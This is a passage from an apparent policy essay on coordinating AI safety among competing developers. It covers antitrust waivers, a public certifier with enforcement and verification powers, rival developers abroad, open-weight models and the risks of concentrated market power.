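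This is why Anthropic has asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The carmakers' case is a reason to take that suspicion seriously, since their meetings were also about technical matters. A waiver would be less open to abuse if it listed the permitted subjects, required an official to attend and excluded any agreement not to exceed a standard.

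Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can already sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against competition claims, as it did for medical supplies during the pandemic. The law fits AI safety agreements poorly, though, because the pandemic agreements were meant to get more goods to hospitals, and a court might doubt that it also covers an agreement to produce less.

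The EU has no equivalent waiver. Constantin notes that it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only standards between competitors it has informally protected since then are those on sustainability. Developers can still rely on a general exception for agreements whose benefits outweigh the loss of competition, but they must judge for themselves whether they qualify and may be fined if they are wrong.

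### What a public certifier could add

A certification law avoids much of this problem because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. Each developer deals separately with the certifier and does not need to know its rivals' plans, only that they must meet the same standard. The law would not protect side deals, such as a promise not to exceed the minimum.

A certifier could also help with verification. At present a company can keep confidential information out of an outside evaluator's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent evaluator, was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Rivals therefore have to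 take the conclusions largely on trust.

A public certifier would face the same conflict between openness and secrecy, but it could examine every developer by the same criteria and publish only whether each had passed. It could also require access by law. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In November he proposed a federal law that would combine embedded evaluators with risk assessments, audits, limits on self-improving AI and control over the general pace of AI development. Hashim had called Anthropic's October draft bill weak.

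A certifier's most important advantage over a private agreement is its power to penalize cheating. In the earlier price example with a weight of 0.57, each of three firms gets €40 million a year from cooperating, worth 40/0.43 = €93 million in total. Cheating brings €120 million, so an expected penalty of €27 million would deter it. With ten firms, cooperation is worth only €28 million to each, and the expected penalty has to be €92 million. If the certifier catches half of all cheaters, the fines have to be twice the expected penalties. Larger groups therefore need stronger enforcement, but cooperation does not require eliminating competitors.

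With fewer developers, the same certification staff could examine each one more closely, but they would have fewer results to compare. A certifier that sees five companies' test results can ask why one of them found no dangerous behaviour. With a single company, it has to rely on that company's account of what is normal.

### Developers outside the agreement

Certification in one country changes the number of developers only in that country. If it left two American companies racing against one in China, there would still be three developers in the race. With the weight of 0.57 used earlier, two developers could keep an agreement but three could not, so the American companies might break theirs because of a Chinese rival that had never signed it.

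Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in the joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards with common measurements and incident reports. The United States and China have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for AI incidents, which helps them respond to an accident but does not commit either country to slow down.

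*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing to halt dangerous advances in capability while keeping today's safe applications available. Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The dispute depends largely on whether the parties to an agreement could check each other's compliance. An agreement would be much easier to keep if they could detect a forbidden training run within weeks rather than a year.

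Open-weight models also make coordination harder. Anyone with enough computing power can continue training one, so a group of cooperating companies may not know who its competitors are. This is less of a problem for limits on the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford, but it becomes more serious if cheaper methods let newcomers get close to the leaders, or if someone leaks the discoveries that companies have agreed not to use.

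### The cost of concentrated power

Even if a smaller group coordinated better, the public might not be better off. A few companies that controlled the most capable AI could charge more for it and would have great influence over the governments and businesses that depended on it. OpenAI, one of the companies most likely to gain that power, acknowledges the danger. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and Brockman, argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman has also warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few entities.

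Concentration can also weaken safety directly. A researcher who objects to a company's practices has fewer places to go if there are only two employers, which reduces the pressure that Amodei describes. If both companies use the same flawed test, most of the world's AI could share an undetected fault that a third company with different methods might have found.

A certifier would find it harder to discipline a few large companies than many smaller ones. Suspending one of ten equally sized developers removes a tenth of the supply, and customers can move to the other nine, whereas suspending one of two removes half, perhaps including systems that hospitals and the government use every day. Officials would be under great pressure to let the company continue, and its managers would know that when deciding how seriously to take the tests.
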